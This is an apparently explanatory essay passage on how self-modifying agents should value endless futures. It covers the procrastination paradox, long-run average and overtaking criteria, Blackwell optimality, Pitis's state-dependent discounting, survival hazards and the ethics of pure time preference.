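Discounting also makes waiting to press the button worse than pressing it now. If pressing now is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, pressing at the next step is worth only 0.99, so a theory that proves only true statements can't prove that waiting is just as good. If all steps up to a deadline are weighted equally instead, earlier versions of the agent may still wait, but the last version has no successor to rely on.

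### Self-trust without proofs

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents Paul Christiano's approach to the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that this approach leads to almost the same paradox.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the paradox in agents that consult an imaginary oracle, which gives the probabilities of what programs will do, including programs that consult it. Each agent must press the button unless the oracle gives probability 1 that a later agent will. Suppose the oracle gave a probability below 1 that an agent will press at step 5 or later. The probability that one will press after step 5 would also be below 1, so the agent at step 5 would have to press, and the first probability should have been 1. The oracle must therefore always give probability 1 that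 a later agent will press, so no agent ever has to.

In the discussion of that post, one commenter notes that someone will press the button if the chain of successors has to end, either because the universe is finite or the first agent built in a limit. Another doubts that agents could keep passing the decision on forever in real life. Someone suggests in reply that discounting would probably make it possible to prove that the agents choose well, because very late actions would hardly matter, but also asks whether a wonderful civilisation that ends after some number of steps could ever be almost as good as one that lasts forever.

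The obstacle may remain even when computing power is limited. *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and speed.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They first consider an agent that chooses its whole policy at once to maximise expected utility. Under an assumption much like modification-independence, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because a fixed policy can again do just as well. They find this result unsatisfying because a powerful agent can't realistically make all its decisions in advance, and an agent that does so never has to trust a later decision.

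An agent that chooses each action separately may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a green and a red button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it should choose red now, so it may end up with $5 instead of $10.

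Demski and colleagues prove that this kind of agent trusts itself under an assumption that excludes such failures, but they find that assumption too strong as well. They then examine modifications that each change only one later choice. Here they assume the agent believes that letting its later self choose the best action is at least as good as forcing a particular action on it. In the research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, this belief can be wrong by up to ε, and the guarantee weakens by no more than ε. Full self-trust would also require the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns.

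Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches, and they exclude endless loops of self-modification that never lead to definite behaviour. Their results also do not provide a best policy for the button that gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, because even an agent that chooses its whole policy at once has no maximum to choose.

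## Other ways of adding up an endless future

A plain sum can't distinguish a perfect agent from a wasteful one if both totals are infinite, but there are other ways to compare endless futures without discounting. Tětek and colleagues suggest exploring them and refer to Nick Bostrom's survey *Infinite Ethics* (2011). They expect this to be difficult because models without discounting are poorly developed, and the only one that open-ended AI algorithms use is a finite deadline.

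Three rewrites show how the alternatives differ. In the first two, an agent that leaves itself alone earns 0.5 units per step forever.

- The lapse: the agent earns nothing for 1,000 steps, after which its original program takes over again and earns 0.5 per step.
- The upgrade: the agent earns nothing for 50 steps and 0.6 per step afterwards, as in the earlier example of a costly self-improvement.
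- The endless wait: the agent's only source of utility is the button that pays 1 − 1/t once, if the agent presses it at step t. Its present policy would press at step 10 and collect 0.9. The rewrite makes it wait at every step.

### The long-run average

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the average value up to step m as

U_m = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m) / m

where r_t is the reward at step t. The long-run average is the number that U_m approaches as m grows without limit.

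After the lapse, the average is 0.495 at step 100,000 and 0.4995 at step 1,000,000, and it approaches 0.5. The average without the lapse is also 0.5, so losing 500 units makes no difference by this measure. The upgrade raises the average from 0.5 to 0.6, and would do so even if it took a million steps. Waiting forever doesn't lower the average, because a single payment averaged over endless steps is zero.

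An agent can lose unlimited total reward without changing its long-run average if the losses become rare enough. For example, an agent that wastes steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on wastes 1,000 of its first million steps and 10,000 of its first hundred million. Its long-run average is the same as if it had wasted none.

Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues, which says that a perfect optimiser's rewrites are harmless, holds only in a weak sense when the future is valued by its long-run average. If that average exists, the induction still shows that every later version attains the same average as the original policy would. But a successor that idles for its first million steps can attain it too, so the theorem no longer rules out any finite harm.

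The agent may also never get back to work. Suppose each version controls one step, can't bind later versions, and does work that has no lasting effect. No single version can change the long-run average, so idling forever and working forever are both equilibria. An agent that can rewrite itself could end the idling by installing a successor that always works, but putting off that rewrite by one more step doesn't lower the average either.

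Ignoring finite losses also has an advantage when the agent is learning. Hutter cites results showing that, for any γ below 1, an agent choosing between slot machines of unknown quality can settle permanently on a worse one. Under the long-run average, no finite amount of experimenting lowers the agent's score.

### When average and discounted value agree

Hutter compares this average with a discounted value that he rescales to lie between 0 and 1. If γ_t is the weight of step t, the value from step k on is

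V_k = (γ_k·r_k + γ_{k+1}·r_{k+1} + …) / (γ_k + γ_{k+1} + …)

His main theorem is that if U_m and V_k each approach a limit as m and k grow, the two limits are equal. It holds for any bounded sequence of rewards and any positive weights that never increase and have a finite sum. For simplicity, he assumes that the agent and the environment are deterministic.

Either limit may fail to exist. In the table, the rewards are all 1 or 0, and "swings" means that the value never settles.

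| Rewards | Long-run average | Geometric weights | Weights 1/(t(t+1)) | Weights about 1/(t·ln² t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | Swings slightly around 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Alternating runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | Swings between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Alternating runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between 0 and 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

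The results depend on how fast the agent's horizon grows with its age. Under geometric discounting, the horizon stays the same length, so long runs of ones or zeros eventually fill it. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted limit exists whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the average exists whenever the discounted limit does. Power discounting meets both conditions, so each limit exists exactly when the other does.

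The theorem concerns V_k for very late steps, when the lapse is long past, so it doesn't imply that a discounting agent is indifferent to the lapse. At step 1, an agent with γ = 0.99 assigns a rescaled value of 0.5 to leaving itself alone and about 0.00002 to the lapse.

Hutter favours quadratic weights such as 1/(t(t+1)), which add up to 1/k from step k on and give the agent a horizon equal to its age. An agent with these weights rejects the lapse. Its best plan is to delay the start of the upgrade from step 1 to step 524, when it has become patient enough. It presses the button at step 2, for a payment of only 0.5.

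The growing horizon has to come from weights attached to dates. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* switches from a fixed horizon to discounting to get rid of the horizon parameter. It warns that an agent that plans as far as step k² when it is at step k can perform very poorly. From step 2 on, such an agent would keep putting off the button press, as the agent with a moving window did with its growing prize.

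### The overtaking criterion

Economists have another way to compare endless futures that still counts finite losses. Let D_T be the running total of one future up to step T, minus the running total of another. The first future overtakes the second if, from some step on, D_T stays above a fixed positive amount. If outcomes are uncertain, the totals are expected totals.

The lapse leaves the agent permanently 500 units behind, so it is worse than leaving the program alone. The upgrade puts the agent permanently ahead after step 300, so it is better. The endless wait leaves the agent 0.9 units behind forever. But the criterion gives no best step at which to press, because pressing at step 11 overtakes pressing at step 10, and so on without end.

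This restores much of the protection that averaging removes. If an agent's present policy is at least as good as every alternative, a successor that loses even 0.002 units in expectation stays that far behind forever, so a perfect optimiser doesn't install it.

The criterion's weakness is that it leaves some pairs of policies unranked. Suppose policy A earns 1, 0, 0, 1 and policy B earns 0, 1, 1, 0, with both patterns repeating forever. A's lead in total reward runs 1, 0, −1, 0, repeating. Neither policy permanently overtakes the other, and the lead doesn't settle at zero.

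An agent that accepts unranked rewrites can lose utility through a series of them. For example, it might start with A, switch to B at step 1, and switch back to A at step 5, losing half a unit of utility on the second switch. It has no grounds to reject that switch, because A's lead over B still keeps changing sign after the half unit is subtracted. But the agent now has half a unit less than if it had kept A throughout, and it can repeat the cycle.

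A realistic agent that foresees the whole cycle at step 1 would reject it. An agent that changes itself only for a strict gain, like Hibbard's, is also safe because it never makes an unranked rewrite. But this rule makes it refuse some rewrites that might count as gains under a more complete ranking.

### Blackwell optimality

Discounting can provide such a ranking if the agent doesn't have to rely on one value of γ. With geometric weights, an agent that goes through the lapse has a value of

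0.5/(1 − γ) − 0.5·(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^999)

The left-hand term is the value of leaving the program alone. The subtracted term is the loss from the lapse, which approaches 500 as γ approaches 1. The long-run average corresponds to multiplying everything by 1 − γ and letting γ go to 1, which makes the loss go to zero. Hutter mentions analyses that keep such higher-order terms.

David Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) uses a criterion that takes every reward into account. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if there is some γ_0 below 1 such that the policy is optimal for every discount factor γ with γ_0 ≤ γ < 1. We can compare two policies the same way, by asking which has the higher value at every γ close enough to 1.

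At every positive γ, the lapse is worse, and waiting forever is worse than pressing at step 10. The upgrade is better at every γ above about 0.9964. The test also ranks policy A above policy B, because A's early unit puts it slightly ahead at every γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the difference is about 0.005 units.

Blackwell proved that an optimal policy of this kind exists in any world with finitely many states and actions where the state settles the probabilities of what follows. The argument has three steps:

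1. At any γ, some policy that chooses its action from the current state alone is optimal. There are only finitely many such policies.
2. The value of each one is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Any two of these values are either identical or cross finitely many times.
3. There is therefore a last crossing below γ = 1. Beyond it the ranking never changes, so a policy that is best at one γ there is best at all of them.

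The proof doesn't apply to the agents of Everitt and colleagues, whose policies depend on the whole history. Each new history is in effect a new state, so there are infinitely many policies to compare and may be no last crossing. In the button example, the best step at which to press comes later and later as γ approaches 1, so no step is best for all γ near 1.

Blackwell's test can fail to rank even two policies. Suppose time is divided into runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps. One policy earns 1 at each step of the odd-numbered runs and 0 at each step of the even-numbered runs, and the other does the opposite. Replacing γ by γ² halves the agent's horizon and nearly reverses the comparison, so the preferred policy switches endlessly as γ approaches 1.

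A real computer has finite memory, so it can run only finitely many programs. If its world were also finite and fully known, the program could be treated as part of the state and Blackwell's proof would apply, though the required γ_0 might still be extremely close to 1. But an agent that learns about an unknown world generally has infinitely many possible belief states, so the proof doesn't cover it.

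Where a Blackwell-optimal policy exists, Theorem 16 applies at every γ from γ_0 on, so an agent that starts with that policy makes no rewrite that causes a loss. If an imperfect agent stays within ε of the best value at every such γ, its expected loss at step t is at most ε/γ^(t−1) for each of them. This bound approaches ε as γ approaches 1, so the exponential growth found by Tětek and colleagues disappears. But the requirement is so strict that even an agent that loses only 0.0001 units at every step fails it, because its shortfall grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

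### Discount factors that depend on the situation

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, keeps discounting but questions whether γ should be the same everywhere. His main example is an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can drop one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying forever on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100.

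Pitis adds four more routes:

| Start | Route | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | Drop to the low path at once | 80 |
| Middle | Stay one step, then drop | 70 |
| High | Drop twice, at once | 70 |
| High | Stay one step, then drop twice | 60 |

No fixed γ can produce these numbers, although nothing about them looks irrational. The table implies that one step on the middle path earns 70 − 80γ and one step on the high path earns 60 − 70γ. The middle path therefore earns 10·(1 − γ) more per step, so staying on it forever should be worth 10 units more than staying on the high path, but in the original numbers it is worth 50 units less. With γ = 0.9, for example, the fixed-discount model gives −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path.

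Pitis derives a more general formula from seven axioms. Four are the usual axioms of expected utility. A fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour, and a sixth requires its plans before an action to agree with its preferences just afterwards. The seventh, horizon continuity, requires that the value of following one policy for n steps and then switching to another approach the value of following the first policy forever as n grows.

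Together, the axioms lead to

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a)·E[U(s′, Π)]

Here the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy Π from the next state s′ onward. R is the reward and Γ (capital gamma) is a discount factor that can vary with the state and action. In one solution to the cliff example, a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a Γ of 0.5, so staying there forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. A step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a Γ of 0.875.

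Γ can exceed 1 for a while. Suppose an agent on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle path, from which its best route is worth 80. If Γ is 1.2 on the high path, the value X of trying to stay there satisfies X = 25 + 1.2·(0.5·X + 0.5·80), so X is 182.5. Meyer and Epstein had earlier capped the factor at 1, because otherwise repeating one step forever would give unbounded utility. Pitis replies that an agent needn't have preferences about histories that can't happen, such as a chess game in which the same opening move occurs forever.

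This freedom can change whether the agent accepts the upgrade. With γ = 0.99 throughout, the agent refuses it. If the designer sets Γ to 1 during the 50 steps of rewriting and to 0.99 otherwise, the upgrade is worth 0.6·100 = 60, compared with 50 for carrying on, so the agent accepts. But if the agent could prepare for as long as it liked, preparing for n steps and then working would be worth 60 for every n, while preparing forever would be worth 0. Horizon continuity rules this out. And if Γ depends on the rewrite itself rather than on what happens in the world, modification-independence fails and Theorem 16 no longer applies.

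Pitis also proves that, for any γ below 1, one can choose rewards that give an ordinary fixed-discount model the same best policy, with the same value, as the true utilities. A perfect optimiser could therefore use the simpler model, but an imperfect agent might not be safe with it, because the model can rank inferior policies in the wrong order.

Suppose an agent on the high path can install only two successors, one that stays there and one that drops to the middle path and stays there. Their true values are 50 and −2. The fixed-discount model with γ = 0.9 gives −30 and −20, so an agent using it would install the second successor, which is worse. Pitis warns that doing better in the simplified model doesn't guarantee doing better in reality. *AdaGamma* (2026) continues research on variable discounting by making the discount factor depend on the state.

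### Bostrom's survey of infinite ethics

Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* deals with the same problem in moral philosophy. If the universe already contains an infinite amount of value, adding a finite amount doesn't change the total, so a theory that only adds up value seems to make every option equally good. Philosophers call this infinitarian paralysis. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, note that exponential discounting avoids it but greatly weakens the case for concern about the far future.

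Some of the remedies Bostrom discusses change how value is added up. One uses the density of value, its average amount per unit of space and time. Like the long-run average, this density is unaffected by the lapse. Another remedy, expansionism, compares the value within larger and larger regions, which amounts to overtaking if time is the only dimension. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* calls expansionism the foremost proposed solution.

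Bostrom also considers hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite ones that still change when a finite amount is added or subtracted. If N stands for an infinite number of steps, leaving the program alone is worth 0.5·N, the lapse is worth 0.5·N − 500 and the upgrade is worth 0.6·N − 30. All three values are infinite, but the upgrade is still worth the most and the lapse the least.

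One method can rank every pair of futures, though some of the rankings are arbitrary. It treats each future's series of running totals as a single number, and a future ranks higher if its total is ahead on a set of steps designated as decisive. For example, policy A might be ahead of policy B at steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, behind at steps 3, 7, 11 and so on, and level at even steps. One of these three sets has to be decisive, and nothing about the policies determines which.

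Another remedy restricts what gets added up, for instance by counting only the difference the agent makes. The lapse makes a difference of −500, so the agent rejects it. But the upgrade makes an infinite difference, as would a rival upgrade that raised the yield to 0.7, and the remedy gives no way to choose between them. There is a similar limit in ethics. Tarsney and Wilkinson find that many ways of extending totals to infinite worlds let people reason as if only the part they can affect existed, provided that part is finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider infinite predictable effects an unsolved problem, though they think such effects are physically improbable.

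In a model where the agent lives forever, any permanent change to its yield has an infinite effect. Considering only finite effects therefore works for temporary damage but not for most self-improvement.

Bostrom also considers changing the rule for choosing actions, so that an agent first maximises its chance of an infinitely good outcome and uses finite values only to break ties. This rule can't guide the choice between the lapse, the upgrade and doing nothing, since all three are certain to lead to an infinite total.

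A more recent proposal, Jonsson and Voorneveld's limit-discounting, compares futures by the limit of their discounted difference as γ approaches 1. For the lapse, the limit is −500, as under overtaking. For policies A and B, the difference shrinks to zero, so they count as equal, whereas Blackwell's test puts A ahead. *Infinite aggregation* (2021) argues more generally that an infinite universe gives no reason to abandon theories that add up value.

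### Why no ranking meets every demand

None of these proposals meets every demand we might place on a ranking of futures, and a series of results in economics explains why. Two of the demands seem modest. Sensitivity requires that one future rank above another if it has more utility at some step and no less at any other. Equal treatment requires that rearranging a future's steps not change its rank.

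Equal treatment and sensitivity contradict each other if equal treatment covers every possible rearrangement. Take the future 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and change the 0 at step 2 to a 1. The new future is better under sensitivity. But both futures contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other, and they are equally good under equal treatment.

Most economists therefore require equal treatment only when the rearrangement involves finitely many steps. Overtaking meets this weaker requirement because two futures that differ only by such a rearrangement have the same running total after the last rearranged step. The requirement still conflicts with continuity, the earlier condition that futures which agree for long enough are nearly equal in value.

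Equal treatment gives a future with one unit of utility at step n and none elsewhere the same value for every n. As n grows, this future matches a future with no utility for more and more steps, so continuity requires their values to converge. The unit must then be worth nothing even at step 1, which contradicts sensitivity. Pitis's horizon continuity leads to the same conflict.

Peter Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) shows that the conflict persists under a milder form of continuity, in which two futures count as close only if their utilities are close at every step. Tjalling Koopmans's *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) assumes a continuous numerical ranking that is sensitive to early utility and doesn't change when the same opening step delays both futures. With some further conditions on how the parts of a future combine, it shows that the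 ranking must be impatient in at least some cases, meaning that it favours having the better of two outcomes sooner.

Even without continuity, the two demands conflict if the agent needs a number for each future. *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (Basu and Mitra, 2003) proves that no ordinary numerical scale satisfies both sensitivity and equal treatment of finitely many steps. The proof constructs a pair of futures for every real number between 0 and 1. Sensitivity forces a gap on the scale between the two futures in each pair, and the two demands together keep these gaps from overlapping. Each gap would then contain a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so the scale can't exist.

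Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a ranking that assigns no numbers to futures can satisfy both demands and compare every pair of futures, but his proof doesn't describe one. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can define such a ranking explicitly, because its existence depends on a form of the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that certain sets exist without constructing them. The arbitrary sets behind the hyperreal method are an example. An agent that has to calculate its preferences can't use such a ranking.

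The table compares each rewrite with the agent's present policy, as judged at step 1. The last column gives the best step to press the button.

| Criterion | Lapse | Upgrade | Endless wait | Best step to press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | Equal | Equal | Worse | None |
| Long-run average | Equal | Better | Equal | All equal |
| Overtaking | Worse | Better | Worse | None |
| Blackwell's test | Worse | Better | Worse | None |
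| Hyperreal totals | Worse | Better | Worse | None |
| Finite differences only | Worse | Unranked | Worse | None |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | Worse | Worse | Worse | 10 or 11 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | Worse | Better | Worse | 32 |
| Weights 1/(t(t+1)) | Worse | Worse until later | Worse | 2 |
| Pitis's variable discount | Depends on Γ | Depends on Γ | Worse | Depends on Γ |
| Deadline at step 1,000 | Worse | Better | Worse | 1,000 |

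## Whether the agent should discount

The criteria in the previous section rank the same rewrites differently, so someone has to choose which criterion an agent should use. The choice depends on whether we judge by what the agent wants, by what its designer wants from it, or by what is morally right. A discount factor can be acceptable by one of these standards and not by another.

The same person may judge discounting differently under different standards. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", but in an earlier after-dinner talk he had seemed to care less about the distant future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was giving his personal discount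 rate in the talk and a public one in the paper.

### What the agent wants

A consistent discount factor needs no correction by the agent's own standard, because it is part of what the agent wants. Hibbard's result implies that a more patient successor looks worse to the agent. For example, the agent with γ = 0.99 that installed the sprinter had no reason to prefer a higher γ.

The case is different if γ is only a shortcut. Suppose the agent's real aim is to maximize its total utility over 1,000 steps, and its planner uses γ = 0.99 because looking further ahead takes too much computing. This planner picks the sprinter, which earns 70 units in all. A planner with γ = 0.999 would pick the steady successor, which earns 500. The second planner is better by the agent's own standard, and would still be better if installing it took 50 idle steps.

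Whether the agent makes this change depends on which part of its program evaluates rewrites. If it compares planners by the undiscounted total, it raises γ. If it passes every decision through the old planner, it values the change at 50 and the sprinter at 50.5, so it keeps the shortcut even though that serves its aim less well. The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates each rewrite with tests, so the agent's own forecast doesn't determine whether the change is kept.

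But an agent with an undiscounted aim shouldn't automatically push γ towards 1. A longer horizon gives errors in its beliefs more time to accumulate and can make learning less stable. The best γ to use as a shortcut is the one that leads to the highest undiscounted total on the agent's current hardware and data, and it may change as they improve.

An agent that really discounts the future and one that uses γ only as a shortcut can make the same choices for a long time, but they choose differently once they can change γ.

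### The designer's reasons

Some designers discount to make the mathematics tractable. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) explains that a γ below 1 guarantees that standard methods of calculating value converge, and that its size also affects how stable learning is. Engineers now treat γ as a setting to tune. Tractability is a reason to use a γ below 1 in the calculation, but not a reason to accept whatever the agent then does. The designer can check whether a higher γ would lead to different choices. This matters because an agent with γ = 0.99 can lose up to 867 of 1,000 units if the correct value is 0.999.

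Discounting can be tractable with more than one γ. Fedus and colleagues trained one network to estimate values for many discount factors at once, then combined the estimates to approximate other ways of weighting future rewards, including hyperbolic discounting. Learning values over several horizons together often improved a strong game-playing system, even when hyperbolic discounting wasn't the goal.

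Uncertainty about the future is a weaker reason to discount. In *An attack on the social discount rate*, Derek Parfit objects that discounting for time instead of probability can lead to the wrong conclusions. Suppose the agent can choose between a 40% chance of 1 unit of utility at step 2 and a 90% chance of 1 unit at step 101. The expected utilities are 0.4 and 0.9. With γ = 0.99, they become about 0.40 and 0.33, so the agent chooses the 40% chance. The agent's probabilities already include the uncertainty, so the discount factor counts it twice.

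Parfit makes a similar reply to the argument from opportunity costs. An early benefit may be worth more because we can reinvest it, but then we should add the returns from reinvestment to the total. For example, the undiscounted comparison for the 50-step upgrade already included the 0.1 units lost with each step of delay.

Avoiding infinite sums is a reason to discount, but hardly a reason to discount much. In *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the economic debate, Greaves reports Partha Dasgupta's reply that an arbitrarily small rate is enough. Greaves gives the example of 10^(−100) per cent a year. For a self-modifying agent, a γ of 0.999999 keeps the sum finite, as 0.99 also does. If the agent's tolerance for error is a thousandth of the highest possible value, its loss can't become total until about step 6.9 million with a γ of 0.999999, compared with step 688 with a γ of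 0.99.

Discounting may not keep total utility finite if utility can grow. Tětek and colleagues note that if the utility available at step t grows like μ^t, the discounted total is finite when γ·μ is below 1 and generally infinite otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the total stays finite if utility grows by 1% per step, because 0.99·1.01 = 0.9999, but not if it grows by 2%. Tětek and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the utility of each step to 1.

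Ramsey weighted all times equally over an endless future and still got finite numbers by measuring a plan's total shortfall from "Bliss", the best attainable rate of enjoyment. He looked for the plan with the smallest shortfall. If the agent's best attainable rate is 0.6 per step, starting the upgrade at once leaves a total shortfall of 30 units, and starting it ten steps later leaves 31. Continuing at 0.5 forever leaves an infinite shortfall. The method can rank plans that reach the best rate or approach it quickly enough, but it can't rank two plans that do neither.

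### When the rewrite changes the risk

The best reason to discount is that the agent might not survive to collect a later reward, as with the uncertain deadline. γ can then stand for its chance of surviving each step. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows might arrive and eat them first. If the crows are equally likely to arrive at any moment, which economists call a constant hazard rate, the bird should discount the berries at a constant rate.

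Fedus and colleagues show that each policy has the same value under discounting as under an explicit hazard. Their model draws the hazard at random at the start of each run, and the agent's actions don't affect it. But a rewrite can change the hazard. No one appears to have published an analysis of this case for self-modifying agents, but a short calculation shows how far a fixed γ can mislead.

Suppose an agent earns 0.5 units per step and has a 1% chance of a permanent breakdown after each step. Its designer represents this risk by setting the discount factor γ to 0.99. The agent can keep its program or choose one of two rewrites. The first takes 20 idle steps and then cuts the risk to 0.1% per step. The second immediately raises earnings to 0.6 units per step but raises the risk to 5%.

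| Choice | Value with γ fixed at 0.99 | Expected total with the actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the program | 50 | 50 |
| Safer program after 20 idle steps | 40.9 | 409 |
| Faster but riskier program | 60 | 12 |

The agent with the fixed γ installs the program with the lowest expected total and rejects the one with the highest. Theorem 16 doesn't rule this out, because the agent is optimising perfectly by its own standard.

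The remedy is to move the risk of breakdown from the discount factor into the agent's beliefs. The agent then treats a breakdown as a possible event, with no utility afterwards, and predicts how likely it is under each successor. Modification-independence still holds if a successor lasts longer because it acts more carefully, but not if the new code is itself less prone to breakdown, because the rewrite then directly affects what happens in the world.

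Only risks that the agent can't influence should remain in γ. The economist Nicholas Stern took a similar approach to climate change. According to Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Stern rejected any preference for earlier utility as such and discounted utility only for an outside risk of human extinction, which he set at 0.1% a year.

Some disasters don't belong in a discount factor. Ramsey warned that a low rate of interest can't adequately represent wars and earthquakes, because they destroy the capital as well as the interest. Similarly, an accident that wrecks half an agent's tools leaves it with fewer resources at later steps, but doesn't make utility at those steps matter less.

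### An unknown hazard

An agent may know that the hazard is constant without knowing how large it is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that it should then discount in a way that looks hyperbolic. Suppose the hazard is λ per day, so that the chance of surviving t days is e^(−λt). If the agent's uncertainty about λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, its overall chance of surviving t days is

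the average of e^(−λt) over all possible λ = 1/(1 + k·t)

With k = 1, this curve produced a preference reversal between 10 units on day 10 and 15 units on day 15 when the agent restarted it each day. But an agent that has survived for s days has learned that its hazard is probably low. Its estimate of the hazard falls from k to k/(1 + k·s), or from 1 to 1/11 by day 10. The chance of surviving another five days is then 1/(1 + 5/11) = 11/16, so on day 10 the 15 units are worth about 10.3 and the agent still prefers to wait.

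Updating the estimate therefore has the same effect as freezing the hyperbola on day 0, which the inconsistent agent could do only by rewriting itself. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) proves more generally that an agent that updates its chances of survival correctly, and otherwise weights utility by delay alone, is time-consistent exactly when those other weights are geometric (or equal). This holds for any pattern of hazard.

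Dasgupta and Maskin point out that Sozou's theory therefore fails to explain why people change their minds. In an example they take from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, people choose in February between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Most choose April 1 but want to postpone as the date approaches. Under Sozou's theory, they should become more determined to start early. If the job is a tax return, for example, Congress might repeal the tax, but the longer the job remains, the less reason they have to hope it will disappear.

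Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation is uncertainty about when a payoff arrives. In their example, the blackbird can wait at a raspberry bush or at a blackberry bush, where the fruit is more nourishing but probably ripens later. Either crop might ripen early. As days pass and neither does, the blackberries lose more of their appeal than the raspberries, and the bird may switch to the raspberries. Dasgupta and Maskin stress that in typical situations the bird gains by switching. An agent that treated every change of mind as inconsistency, and bound its successor to wait for the blackberries whatever happened, would lose that gain.

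Rewriting complicates Sozou's result because a new program may not share the old one's hazard. Suppose k is 0.01 per step and the agent has survived 1,000 steps. Its chance of surviving another 100 is 11/12, or about 92%. If a new program faces a new hazard, as uncertain as the old one was at the start, its chance of surviving 100 steps is 1/2. A new program that earns 0.6 per step would earn about 42 units on average over the next 100 steps, while the old program, at 0.5 per step, would earn about 48. An agent that used the old program's survival odds for the new one would expect about 57 units and make the change.

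### The moral case against discounting

After we account for risk, we are left with what economists call pure time preference, which gives utility less weight merely because it comes later. The basic objection is that the date of a headache doesn't affect how much it matters to cure it. Greaves traces this appeal to impartiality from Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century through Ramsey to many present-day economists and philosophers. Even John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, agreed that time alone gives no grounds for discounting well-being.

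Greaves adds an argument based on what is good for each person. Suppose Sarah could live either now, with a lifetime well-being of 50, or a century from now, with 51, and the choice affects nobody else. The later life is better for her. But at a discount rate of 1% a year, its well-being counts for about 19, so discounting favours the earlier life, which is worse for her.

In *Against Discount Rates*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) tests the idea with extreme cases. At 5% a year, saving one person from torture today would justify the torture of 168 people a century later. Applied to the past, the same rate would justify burning over 1.2 billion people to death today if that could save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600.

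A defender could discount the future but not the past. Greaves shows that this leads to predictable regret. Ben discounts each later day by 60%, so on Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday to two on Wednesday. By Wednesday both days count equally for him, and he wishes he had chosen the two. Unlike an agent with a moving window, Ben never wants to reverse a decision while he still can, so this kind of regret gives an agent no motive to rewrite itself. An agent with γ = 0.99 could install the sprinter even though it foresees that its successor will regret the choice.

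### Partiality and sacrifice

The main moral defence of discounting is that we may care more about people close to us. Mogensen develops a version he calls discounting for kinship, under which we may give our children's interests more weight than our grandchildren's, and so on down the generations. Simon Caney objects that someone's place in time is the wrong kind of feature to affect their moral status. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower status.

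Parfit doubted that partiality extends to grave harms. *Energy Policy and the Further Future* gives the example of accidental death from escaped radiation. Mogensen answers that special ties matter even then. If someone can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, the reasons against doing so are much stronger when the one is their own child.

Parfit's other objection, which bears directly on rewriting, was that ties of this kind would require a discount rate that declines over time. Such a rate can make an agent inconsistent. Suppose each generation gives itself a weight of 1, the next generation 0.55 and the one after that 0.325, with later weights levelling off at 0.1. A project would take 0.57 units from the next generation and give 1 unit to the one after it. The present generation approves because it values the loss at 0.31 and the gain at 0.325. The next generation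 disapproves because it values the loss at 0.57 and the gain at 0.55. An agent that always used the living generation's weights would therefore have a reason to bind its successors.

Even if the defence succeeds, it doesn't support the discount rates common in models of agents. Mogensen reports that William Nordhaus, an economist who accepts pure time preference, uses 1.5% a year. For an agent that takes one step a day, that rate gives a γ of about 0.99996. With γ = 0.99, utility a year away would count less than 3% as much as utility today.

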